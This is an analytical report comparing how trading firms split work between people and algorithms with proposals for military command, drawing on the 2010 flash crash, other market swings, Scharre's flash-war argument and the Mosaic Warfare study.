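# Automated execution and human strategy in algorithmic trading as a model for military command

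## What did trading firms give to machines, and what did they keep?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some or all of the details of buy and sell orders and sends them without a person approving each one. Over the past few decades, it has displaced the traders who worked on exchange floors. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a guide for national regulators, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. In the usual account of trading firms, programs place orders at speeds no person can follow, while people keep control of strategy and of how much the firm can lose.

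Armed forces face a related choice, because some weapons and defences already act faster than their operators can. Some writers on military AI treat the markets as a warning of what happens when opposing machines react to each other. Others propose a similar division of labour for war, with machines running single engagements and commanders keeping the larger decisions. Both comparisons depend on how trading firms actually divide work between people and machines, which varies much more than the phrase "human strategy, automated execution" implies.

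Trading firms handed orders over to machines partly because of regulation. Lange, Lenglet and Seyfert (2016), in *Cultures of High-frequency Trading*, trace the move from traders who clicked a mouse for each order to programs that decide and send orders on their own. A US rule of 2005 and an EU directive of 2007 ended the old exchanges' monopolies, so the same share now traded in several places at once. US brokers had to route each order automatically to the exchange with the best price. European brokers had to compare the venues themselves, which people could not do efficiently by hand.

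### The path of one order

Suppose a fund manager decides to sell 100,000 shares in a company. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes how a large institution handles such a decision. The manager enters the order in an order management system, software that tracks the fund's holdings and cash. The order must pass checks against the firm's rules and the law, and the system may merge it with colleagues' orders for the same share. If another fund in the firm wants to buy the shares, the firm can sometimes match the two orders internally and send only the remainder to market.

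The order then goes to a trader at a trading desk, who picks an execution algorithm. This is a program that splits a trade someone has already decided on into small orders and carries them out over time. Brokers offer several standard types. One spreads the trade evenly over a period, another aims for the period's volume-weighted average price, and another keeps to a set percentage of market volume. The trader also sets the control parameters, the limits within which the program will act alone: a start time, an end time, a price beyond which it must not trade, and a maximum share of market volume.

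The broker receives the parent order, which is the whole trade a person wants done. A single algorithm splits it into child orders, the small orders that go to market. The algorithm sets each child order's size and price, how long it stays open, whether other traders can see it, and which exchange or private venue gets it. Software at the exchange matches the child order with an opposite one or leaves it waiting. Completed trades go back to the institution, whose system divides the proceeds among its funds by rules that people wrote beforehand.

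| Stage | What a person chooses | What a program determines |
|---|---|---|
| Fund manager | Which share, buy or sell, how many | Nothing, in the simplest case |
| Order management system | The compliance rules | Whether the order passes, and whether to merge it with others |
| Trading desk | The algorithm, the times, the price limit, the share of volume | Nothing |
| Broker's algorithm | The design, in advance | Size, price, timing, visibility and venue of every child order |
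| Exchange | The matching rules, in advance | Which orders trade with each other |

Beason and Wahal studied one large broker's records of 2.3 million parent orders that 961 institutions sent to four standard algorithms between 2012 and 2016. The average parent order was for $287,000 of stock (the median was $17,000), ran for 84 minutes and made up 4.8 percent of trading in that stock while it ran. It produced 126 child orders, of which 38 led to a trade. Nobody at the desk approved those 126 orders, though a trader with the right software could watch them being sent and could cancel the parent order.

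Institutions used the controls they had. Many parent orders carried price or volume limits, and clients often cancelled orders before the program had finished. Their orders totaled $675 billion, of which $388 billion was executed. Beason and Wahal do not establish why so much went unfilled, but one explanation they offer is that some desks are not proficient at setting the algorithm's parameters. If so, the work left to people requires a skill that some of them lack and that the program does not supply.

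The work that institutions handed over also affects what they pay to trade. Beason and Wahal write that clients "turn over the mechanics of trading" to an algorithm they cannot influence. An aggressive child order, one priced to trade at once, moved the market price by about two hundredths of a percent within ten seconds. Even a passive order, which waits for someone else to accept its price and may never trade, moved it by a little under one hundredth of a percent. Parent orders whose share of aggressive child orders was one standard deviation higher had expected trading costs 10 to 23 percent higher. The investor bears the combined cost of thousands of small choices that no person made. The figures come from a single broker and stop in 2016, so they are better evidence for how the arrangement works than for today's exact costs.

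### Three arrangements under one name

In the sale just described, a person decided on the trade and a program executed it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, classifies such a program as an "order execution" algorithm, which generates and submits orders after someone has made the investment decision. The regulation distinguishes this from an "investment decision" algorithm, which determines what to buy or sell.

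Many trading firms use investment decision algorithms. Their staff write a strategy, test it and switch it on, and from then on the program picks the trades. Min and Borch (2022) write in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* that people develop the algorithms, but the algorithms make the actual decisions to send orders. High-frequency trading is the extreme case, fully automated trading that reacts to market data in thousandths of a second or less. Lange and colleagues give the example of a bond traded in New York and a futures contract on the same bond traded in Chicago. A price change in New York takes about 13 milliseconds to show up in the Chicago price. A firm with a faster line can react in about eight milliseconds, and earns a small profit each time. Someone at that firm decided, perhaps months earlier, that the gap was worth exploiting, but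 no person decides on the individual trades.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reviewed a sample of these firms in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) and called them a major source of liquidity (ready buyers and sellers) in many of the most active markets.

A firm can go further and let a program learn the strategy. People choose the data, the limits and a goal, such as profit after costs, and a training process finds the rule that connects market conditions to orders. Under ESMA's guidance, a firm should consider testing such a program again after retraining it. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change in behaviour that nobody has tested.

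"Human strategy, automated execution" is an accurate description only where a person decides on each trade. Where staff write a strategy and a program runs it, the program chooses what to trade and when. Where a program learns the strategy, people may not be able to state the rule it follows. Firms also mix these arrangements. An automated strategy can send its decisions to a separate execution algorithm, and the European rules also allow for cases in which a program picks the trade and a person carries it out by hand.

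Adding a human approval step does not necessarily change which arrangement a firm has. Some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they go out. ESMA still classes this trading as algorithmic if a program set the price, size or timing, because the trader's authorisation does not change how they were set. ESMA's legal category is therefore wider than the definition at the start of this section.

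### How fast to sell

Even in the simplest arrangement, the trader has to tell the program how to behave, and the best-known mathematical treatment of that instruction is the Almgren–Chriss model. In the model, a large sale pushes the price down, especially if it is quick, but selling slowly leaves the seller holding shares that may lose value for unrelated reasons.

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, divide the time available, T, into periods of length τ. They write n_k for the number of shares sold in period k and x_k for the number still unsold at the end of it. Cost here means the gap between what the shares were worth at the start and what the seller finally receives. Nobody knows it in advance, so it has an expected value E and a variance V, a measure of how widely the result may scatter around that expectation. With the simplest assumption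 about how prices respond to selling, these are

E = a fixed amount + (η/τ) × the sum of n_k²

V = σ²τ × the sum of x_k²

where η measures how far the price gives way to faster selling and σ is the volatility of the share. Because E contains the square of each sale, a few big sales cost more than many small ones. V grows with the square of what remains unsold, so delay adds risk. The model then looks for the schedule that minimises

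E + λV

and λ is the number a person chooses. It expresses aversion to risk, as the amount of extra expected cost the seller will accept to remove one unit of variance. For a starting holding of X shares, the best schedule leaves

x_j = X × sinh(κ(T − t_j)) / sinh(κT)

shares unsold at time t_j, with κ roughly equal to √(λσ²/η). The hyperbolic sine, sinh, gives a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. A larger κ means earlier selling, so a nervous seller or a volatile share speeds the program up, and a market that reacts badly to large sales slows it down.

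Almgren and Chriss illustrate the model with a trader who has five days to sell a million shares, making one sale a day. The stock starts at $50 a share and has an annual volatility of 30 percent. They set λ, which measures the trader's aversion to risk, at one millionth per dollar. Their formula then gives sales of about 458,000 shares on the first day, 252,000 on the second, 142,000 on the third, 86,000 on the fourth, and 62,000 on the fifth.

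| Instruction | Shares sold on day one | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore risk (λ = 0) | 200,000 | $662,500 | about $1.04 million |
| λ = one millionth per dollar | about 458,000 | about $911,000 | about $603,000 |
| Avoid all risk | 1,000,000 | about $2.56 million | zero, by the model's construction |

The mathematics can rule out schedules with a higher expected cost for the same uncertainty, but it cannot determine which of these rows is best. Almgren and Chriss call the evaluation of uncertainty "partly subjective" because it depends on the trader's tolerance for risk. The trader expresses that tolerance as a single number, and the program calculates the schedule from it. This is about as clean a division between human purpose and machine calculation as finance offers.

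The division between trader and program is clean because the model assumes that price changes are random and independent of one another. The market's movements during the sale therefore carry no information about what comes next, and the program can fix the whole schedule before selling the first share. Almgren and Chriss acknowledge that this assumption can fail. For a scheduled event such as an earnings announcement, they have the program follow one schedule before the news and another after it, and the trader must judge which outcome has occurred. For an unexpected event, they can only recommend watching the market and reacting quickly. The person who chose λ must therefore also notice when the model's assumptions no longer hold. Someone also has to estimate η, which Almgren and Chriss admit is difficult, and a wrong estimate will spoil the schedule however carefully the trader has thought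 about risk.

The form of the instruction also matters. Instead of fixing λ, a trader could express caution by asking for the schedule with the smallest loss at a 95 percent confidence level. When Almgren and Chriss recalculate that schedule halfway through the sale, it changes even if nothing surprising has happened, whereas a schedule based on a fixed λ stays the same.

People can easily misjudge what they have fixed, even with a simpler instruction. Suppose the trader tells the algorithm to sell the fund manager's 100,000 shares at 10 percent of market volume. When 50,000 shares a minute are trading, the program sells 5,000 a minute and finishes in 20 minutes. If volume triples to 150,000 a minute, the program sells 15,000 a minute and finishes in under seven. The program has followed the instruction exactly, but the trader did not see that a rate set relative to everyone else's trading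 puts no limit on the speed of the sale. A minimum duration would have limited the speed, and a price limit would at least have stopped the selling once the price had fallen far enough.

The mistake is natural because on an ordinary day the percentage does behave like a speed. But when volume surges, the same percentage means faster selling, and volume can surge because other people are trying to sell. A flash crash is a very fast, deep price fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours. US regulators gave a large sale on this kind of instruction a prominent place in their account of the flash crash of May 6, 2010.

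### Limits and ways to stop

Markets and firms use several safeguards to control these programs. A pre-trade limit automatically checks each order before it reaches the market. It can be a hard block, which stops the order, or a soft warning, which a trader can override. A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops it from sending new ones. A circuit breaker halts trading under an exchange's or regulator's rule when prices move too far too fast.

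The European regulation shows fairly well what people at a trading firm still do once programs choose the trades. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm. Before it goes live, the firm must set limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of venues it uses. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.

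In the five seconds before the alert appeared, a program that reacts in eight milliseconds, like the one trading between New York and Chicago, could respond about 600 times. During that time, the firm depends entirely on limits that someone set earlier without knowing what market conditions would be that day.

### The military terms

An engagement is a single use of force against a target, from detection to the weapon's effect. A battery that detects an incoming missile, tracks it and fires an interceptor at it has fought one engagement, whether or not the interceptor hits.

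Military doctrine commonly sorts decisions about war into three levels. At the strategic level, a country or alliance decides what it is fighting for and what resources to commit. At the operational level, commanders plan and run campaigns, which are series of actions over weeks or months meant to achieve those aims. The tactical level covers battles and engagements. The levels overlap in practice, since a single strike on the wrong building can have strategic consequences.

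In this report, operational command means deciding which engagements to seek in pursuit of a campaign's aims, where and when to seek them, and how much to give up for them. (NATO also uses the term in a different sense, for a specific legal authority over forces.) For the missile battery, the operational questions are which of two cities to protect and how many interceptors to hold back for next week. The word may mislead business readers, who use "operational" for a company's daily routine, because the military's operational level sits above the fighting.

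Two further terms describe a person's role when a machine acts. A human in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop supervises the machine as it acts and can intervene. A trader watching child orders go out is on the loop, and so is an officer who monitors a battery in automatic mode, ready to override it. If the battery cannot fire until the officer consents, the officer is in the loop.

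Being in the loop is often the stronger form of control, but it can be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a shot, and only the machine's identification of the target to go on, may contribute little to the decision beyond consent.

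## Who compares trading with war, and what do they match with what?

Some writers treat trading as a warning about war. They argue that competition for speed pushed people out of trading decisions and left programs to interact in ways nobody had planned, and that the same could happen between armed forces. Trading can also serve as a model for dividing the work of command. One detailed military proposal closely resembles a trading firm's arrangement, though its writers compare it with ride-sharing apps rather than trading.

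### From flash crash to flash war

The warning owes much to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) begins by arguing that the harm any faulty autonomous system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before a person can correct it. A supervisor with an off switch helps only if the machine is slow enough for the supervisor to react. A steering wheel lets an attentive driver prevent an accident when a self-driving car is moving slowly, but at highway speed in dense traffic it may offer only "the illusion of control".

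Scharre combines this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, failures that are bound to occur in a complex system whose parts affect each other quickly. Testing makes them rarer, but nobody can test every combination of events. When one failure sets off the next within seconds, operators have no time to work out what is going wrong.

Everyone involved in a nuclear power station wants the system to run safely, but in war an opponent is trying to make it fail. Scharre compares this with the stock market, where competing firms keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can find out in advance how the programs will interact. If a firm's program becomes predictable, rivals can also manipulate it into acting against the firm's interests, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

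The main example is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes. Scharre reports that US regulators found that a large automated sale ran unusually fast and interacted with high-frequency trading programs. He acknowledges that other researchers dispute this account, and he claims only that automated trading made the fall worse. That is enough for the argument, which requires only an example of competing programs amplifying a shock.

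In the last step, each side wants to react faster than the other, which requires more automation, and the automation speeds up the fighting again. An unexpected interaction could then start a "flash war", an escalation that people cannot stop in time. Stock markets have circuit breakers for such moments, and on one day in August 2015 falling prices tripped more than 1,000 of them. War has no arbiter to halt it, so Scharre concludes that armed forces must build their own safeguards.

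The race between trading firms to react first to New York bond prices is good evidence that competitors will pay for speed. Speed does not always bring such a large advantage in combat. Scharre points out that homing missiles already steer themselves, so having a person authorise targets may add little delay, and that soldiers attacking on foot are slow enough for a defender to make a decision. The pressure to react quickly is greatest when many missiles or rockets arrive at once. At least 30 countries already have defences that can fire at such threats without waiting for approval. A flash war would probably require this kind of automation to spread well beyond the defence of ships and bases.

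Scharre's remedy also divides the work between people and machines, but it does so differently from a trading firm. The machine tracks and aims, and a person approves every engagement. In Scharre's account, the US C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells over military bases, works this way. It identifies incoming rounds and marks no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and an operator then confirms each target. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker, because one mistaken shot does not automatically lead to another. A trading firm that followed the same principle would need someone to approve each of the 126 child orders in an average parent order.

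### Later versions of the warning

Scharre returned to the comparison in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). He borrows the term "battlefield singularity" from Chinese military academics, who use it for the point at which combat outpaces human decision-making. He again contrasts markets, where a circuit breaker can take a stock offline, with battlefields, which have nothing similar.

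In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Scharre says machine warfare could spread over several decades from missile defence to swarms of thousands of drones along a whole front. People would then be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the machines' general guidance or add new parameters but not to intervene in real time. Scharre calls high-frequency trading an example of "this exact kind of behaviour".

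A supporter of human strategy and automated execution would want commanders to have a job much like the coach's. In the interview, however, that job is what remains after people have lost control of the fighting. Scharre worries mainly about escalation. A soldier can make sense of a vague instruction to use force in self-defence but not start a war, and Scharre doubts that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way. A trader's price limit is easier to automate because it is a number.

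Scharre also expects competition to push armed forces towards this arrangement even if they dislike it. The interview quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre considers the outcome still open because armed forces can choose how to use the technology.

According to the organisation AI and Faith, Scharre also draws a warning from Knight Capital, a trading firm whose own software ran out of control for 45 minutes. The military equivalent is a flaw in one side's own weapons. This differs from a flash crash, in which rival firms' programs react to each other. Scharre notes that identical weapons share the same software flaws, so a whole fleet could make the same mistake at once, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

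The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that if programs can cause a crash in a tightly regulated market, they could also cause a flash war. It adds that human intervention made the 2010 crash worse, because investors sold parts of their portfolios. If so, the crash is also a reason to be cautious about Scharre's remedy, since a person who misreads events and intervenes may add to the damage.

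### Human command and machine control

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) proposes "human command and machine control", the closest military proposal to the trading firm's division of labour. Clark, Patt and Schramm wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a US defence think tank, with sponsorship from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The study recommends that the United States replace some of its large ships, aircraft and troop formations with many smaller units, often unmanned, that can combine in different ways. Commanders and their staffs would struggle to coordinate so many units by hand, so a machine would do much of the planning.

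A commander decides on the overall approach to an operation, then enters the tasks into a computer along with an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. In the study's war games, an order specified the nature, context, priority, timing, risk tolerance and location of each task. The control system identifies the units it can communicate with, and the commander chooses which of them it may use. Those units then "bid" for tasks, and the strength of a bid depends on how well the unit could do the job. In the games, the system used the bids to assemble three possible plans, each with its own units and tactics, and the commander picked one.

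Clark and colleagues compare this process to an auction and to Uber, which assigns a passenger to a suitable driver nearby. A trading desk would also fit, because a trader gives a program a task, a time limit and an acceptable level of risk, and leaves the details to the program. The timescales are similar too. A turn in the war games represented roughly two to six hours, and the average parent order in Beason and Wahal's data ran for 84 minutes. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, people in the CSBA games defined the objectives and the risk, and a machine controller turned them into "possible options for execution", a description that would also suit a trading firm.

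Under this scheme the commander approves a plan but not each shot. Commanders in the games who disliked all three plans could not write their own. They had to change their orders and run the system again, which kept them from falling back on habits an enemy could predict. Similarly, traders can cancel a parent order and enter a new one, but they do not choose the child orders.

Clark and colleagues want AI that predicts how well a plan would carry out the commander's orders. They rule out a system that would decide which tasks to do, write its own orders and approve its own plan. In the terms of the European trading rules, the first is an order execution algorithm and the second is an investment decision algorithm.

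The study tested the idea in three war games set in about 2035. Mosaic teams, which had the new forces and planning system, faced the same scenarios as a team with conventional ones. The Mosaic teams planned faster and carried out more actions at once. In the third and hardest game, only they achieved their objective, and the platforms they lost cost less than a third as much as those the conventional team lost.

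These results are weak evidence for the division of labour itself. The Mosaic side had more people, and the control system was a simplified stand-in for one that did not yet exist. As the study had hypothesised, commanders quickly came to trust the machine. But this looks as much like automation bias as well-founded trust, because participants tended to accept its plans "without significant question or analysis" and focused on a single score for each plan's overall merit.

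The enemy in the games followed a script, which the organisers could adjust, so no live opponent was trying to outwit either side. The Almgren–Chriss model has a similar limitation because it assumes that price changes are random and independent, while a commander's plan has to work against an enemy who is studying it.

Clark and colleagues call for further games with a live opponent, and for research into what happens when adversaries field Mosaic forces of their own. The second question is relevant to the flash-war argument because a Mosaic force is meant to act faster than the enemy can decide. If both sides had one, they would face the incentives that Scharre describes. Clark and colleagues also recognise that an enemy confused by American deployments might mistake them for preparations to attack, and strike first.

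### Hyperwar and machines that advise

In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, described a more extreme possibility, which they called hyperwar. Steel (2021), in *Hyperwar*, quotes their definition of it as a conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, so responses become almost instantaneous. Under the CSBA proposal, a commander would still choose a plan before the forces act, even though the choice takes time.

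Beyond the definition, Steel predicts that machines will take over tactical decisions and people will keep strategic ones. This seems similar to the trading firm's arrangement, but it leaves out the operational level in between, where commanders decide which engagements to seek, so it does not settle who would run the campaign.

Keeping the slow decisions for people may also achieve little if machines supply the information and advice behind them. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) illustrates this with a fictional war between the United States and China. No weapon in the story can use lethal force without human approval. Each country has an AI system that interprets intelligence and recommends actions, and China also lets its system start non-lethal preparations automatically. After a fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship at 4:35 in the morning, each system interprets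 the other side's precautions as signs of an attack. Leaders authorise every strike, and by 6:24 a limited nuclear exchange has killed millions. The story can show how such a war might happen, but not how likely it is.

Price and colleagues take their financial example from the Man Group, a hedge fund company whose engineers could not explain why a learning system made the trades it did. The company quarantined the system at first, then expanded its use after test runs showed consistent profits, although it still could not explain all the trades. The example matches a trading program that learns its own strategy with a military system that advises on strategy. The match is weakest on how people come to trust the machine, because a fund can judge a program by a long run of trades, while a country has few wars by which to judge a military system.

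### Matching the parts

None of these works pairs the parts of a trading firm with the parts of a military command one by one, but the table does. In the table, a "mission order" gives a unit a task and limits on how to carry it out. Rules of engagement set when and against whom a force may use its weapons. Fire control is the equipment and software that tracks a target and aims and fires a weapon at it.

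| In trading | In war | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Investment decision | Campaign aim | Loosely: a firm can measure its result in money |
| Parent order | Mission order | Closely: both state a task and its limits |
| Execution algorithm | Fire control | Loosely: the algorithm manages many small trades, and fire control handles one engagement |
| Risk limits | Rules of engagement, permitted areas and times, ammunition | Closely for areas, times and ammunition, loosely for rules that require judgement |
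| Risk desk | Higher headquarters | Loosely: a risk desk checks traders independently, while a headquarters also gives the orders |
| Circuit breaker | Officer who approves each engagement | Loosely: a circuit breaker stops everyone, and the officer stops one side |
| Exchange | No clear counterpart | Enemies have no shared institution that sets rules and can halt the fighting |

Scharre compares the circuit breaker to the approving officer and notes that war has no outside regulator. Clark and colleagues describe task orders that support the match between a parent order and a mission order, although they do not draw that parallel themselves. None of these writers makes the other pairings.

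Some military limits work the same way as trading limits. A launcher with four interceptors cannot fire a fifth, and software can block an attack on a target outside a permitted area. A rule that depends on whether an approaching aircraft intends to attack is harder to check automatically, because someone has to interpret what the pilot is doing.

The comparison most likely to mislead matches an execution algorithm with fire control. Fire control is more like the software that handles a single child order once the algorithm has decided to send it. The algorithm itself is closer to the CSBA control system, which turns one task into jobs for many units. A broker's algorithm chooses its own child orders, so armed forces that fully copied this arrangement would have machines choose many of the engagements as well as fight them.

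## What happened in the flash crashes?

Scharre's warning about flash wars draws mainly on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, which investigators later reconstructed almost second by second. The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market.

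The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and in May 2010 each contract was worth about $55,000. Investors can also bet on the index through SPY, a fund whose shares trade like company stock. The two prices normally move together because arbitrage firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

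Markets were already weak that day. CME Group, which owns the exchange, points to the Greek debt crisis and the violence in Athens the day before. By the afternoon, prices were unusually volatile and there were fewer buyers than usual. A mutual fund company then decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it already owned. It instructed an execution algorithm to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no price limit or minimum duration.

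| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling. High-frequency firms, arbitrage firms and long-term investors buy the contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency firms sell about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought. The E-mini falls about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, many with each other, but add only about 200 to their combined holdings. |
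| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The E-mini steadies and then begins to recover, followed by SPY. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the fall. |

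The pause came from a safeguard in the exchange's software. Many investors leave stop orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. When the software detected that a chain of these orders would move the E-mini more than six index points, it stopped matching orders. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, and then an auction set a new price.

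The recovery in Chicago did not immediately help the rest of the market. Sell orders for individual shares, many of them from small investors, kept arriving after most of the buyers had gone. Some shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, sold for a penny.

### An instruction obeyed exactly

The seller was Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. People there decided what to sell, how much, and why. They also approved, or at least accepted, the 9 percent rule. The program then ran as instructed, so a malfunction doesn't explain its part in the crash.

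The firm had made a sale of this size within the previous year. The regulators' staff found that for that sale it combined manual trading with several algorithms that used price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, or fewer than 250 a minute. On May 6 the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute, and finished the whole order in about 20 minutes. Nautilus reports that the firm wanted to complete the sale before the market closed at 4 p.m., so it had almost an hour and a half to sell.

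Tying the selling rate to volume is dangerous because volume does not measure how many contracts new buyers are willing to keep. When one high-frequency firm sells a contract to a second, which sells it to a third, the exchange records two more trades, but none of the firms keeps the contract for long. In the 14 seconds before the pause, these firms traded 27,000 contracts and kept about 200. At 9 percent of volume, those trades alone would have allowed the algorithm to sell 2,430 contracts, about 12 times as many as the firms kept.

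The failure therefore occurred when someone translated the human strategy into parameters for automated execution. The aim of hedging a portfolio by the end of the day was sensible, but the resulting instruction was open-ended in the same way as the one in the earlier example of the 100,000 shares.

The seller can blame speed less convincingly than anyone trading in those last 14 seconds, because nine minutes passed between the start of the sale and the steepest part of the fall. A trader on the loop, watching the child orders go out, would have had time to see that the program was selling ten times faster than on the previous occasion and to cancel the parent order. Supervision could have worked here if someone was watching and knew what rate to expect.

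### Was the order to blame?

CME Group objected to the emphasis on one customer's order. In a statement after the staff report came out, it said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the E-mini volume that day, and that the customer accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the three and a half minutes before the low. It also said that more than half of the order was sold while prices were rising again. This agrees with the regulators' figures, which show that the algorithm had about 40,000 contracts left to sell when the exchange paused trading.

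These are fair objections to the claim that one sale pushed the market down by itself, but they are weaker evidence that the order was harmless. Total volume includes the contracts that fast traders passed among themselves, so any lasting sale looks small by comparison. The fund company's overall position changed that day by the largest one-day amount for any E-mini trader since the start of the year. Nautilus calls the order "basically unremarkable", but the regulators' staff found only two single-day sales as large in the preceding 12 months, one of them by the same firm.

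The harm a given amount of trading does also depends on market conditions. In a note published in November 2025, Federal Reserve economists compared two bursts of trading in US government bonds that year. The first, on March 31, barely moved yields because plenty of firms were willing to take the other side. A similar burst on April 7, when liquidity was low, moved the price much further. An order of ordinary size can therefore be dangerous when liquidity is low, so a fixed percentage of volume is a poor substitute for judgement about market conditions.

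Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied what the fast traders did. They had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including the account on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up a large position, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the others, about 190 on an average day, as market makers. Kirilenko and colleagues chose both groups from their trading on the three days before the crash, so an account's behaviour on May 6 did not affect which group it was in.

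For each group they estimated how its holdings changed from one second to the next:

Δy_t = α + φΔy_(t−1) + δy_(t−1) + the sum of β_i Δp_(t−i) for i from 0 to 20 + ε_t

y_t is the number of contracts the group holds at second t, Δy_t is the change in that number, and Δp is the change in price. The β coefficients measure how the group's buying and selling relate to price changes in the same second and in each of the previous 20 seconds. δ measures how strongly the group returns to a small position, and ε is what the equation doesn't explain.

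On the three ordinary days, the high-frequency accounts tended to buy during seconds when the price rose and sell during seconds when it fell. The market makers did the opposite, as traditional dealers do. During the crash, the market makers' pattern changed but the high-frequency accounts' pattern did not. This suggests that the fastest programs did not malfunction or suddenly change strategy. Their selling may still have done more damage than usual, because selling into a falling price is more harmful when few others are buying.

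The fast traders took on too few contracts to stop the fall. The high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Kirilenko and colleagues found that a third group bought most of the difference. This group probably included many arbitrage firms buying E-minis while selling the matching shares elsewhere. But their data covers only completed trades, so it cannot show who withdrew offers to buy as the market emptied. They also decline to draw causal conclusions from the equation, since prices and holdings affect each other.

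Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, argue that an interruption in arbitrage between markets played a large part in the crash. While arbitrage works, a large seller in Chicago can in effect reach buyers in other markets. When it stops, the seller has only the local buyers. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, describes evidence that the prices of the E-mini and SPY diverged seconds before the plunge, as did quotes for the same share on different exchanges. The shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

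At the widest point, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1 percent less than the price at which SPY could be sold. Firms ordinarily compete to exploit far smaller gaps within milliseconds, but this time they were absent. Their absence was expensive for the fund company, which sold most of its contracts after the link broke. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates the excess cost at $98.6 million to $229.8 million, or about 2.4 to 5.6 percent of the order's value. On this account the fund company was one of the crash's victims, though a price limit would have spared it much of the loss.

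Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. It shows the order of events, but arbitrage firms may have stopped trading because they saw trouble coming, in which case the widening gaps were a symptom rather than a cause. Yueshen also accepts that the cause of the crash is still unknown. Another possible contributor emerged in 2015, when US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of manipulating E-mini prices with orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty.

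Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". That seems right, and the competing explanations are largely compatible. A large sale can start the pressure, fast traders can become unable to take on more contracts, and a break between markets can then cut off the remaining buyers. This account is consistent with Scharre's limited claim that automated trading made the fall worse, but the 2010 evidence does not strongly support the further claim that rival algorithms caused the crash on their own.

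### Treasury bonds, sterling and crypto

The US government bond market had a similar episode on October 15, 2014, but in the opposite direction. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the ten-year Treasury bond fell by about 0.16 percentage points and then rose back. Since a bond's yield falls when its price rises, this was a flash rally. Five US agencies, including the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC, published a joint report in July 2015. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour before the swing, but the agencies found no single cause for it.

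The Treasury inquiry found no counterpart to the 75,000-contract order. Automated trading firms did more than half of the trading, and both they and the banks offered to trade smaller amounts as prices became volatile. A fast swing can therefore occur without any one identifiable instruction causing it, which makes the Treasury case a better example than the 2010 crash of what Perrow meant by a normal accident. Such an event is also harder to prevent by writing better parameters.

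Sterling fell about 9 percent against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, and recovered much of the loss within minutes. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, published the official inquiry in January 2017. It blamed a combination of factors: few people trade sterling at that hour, some traders who had sold options on the currency had to sell more of it as the price fell, and stop orders added to the selling.

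The inquiry also found that the staff on duty in that time zone had less experience with sterling, smaller risk limits, and less knowledge of which algorithms suited the conditions. The programs could therefore trade at hours when the people overseeing them were less capable. A firm that leaves strategy to people needs suitable staff on duty whenever its programs can trade, and some firms apparently had only less suitable staff available for sterling that night.

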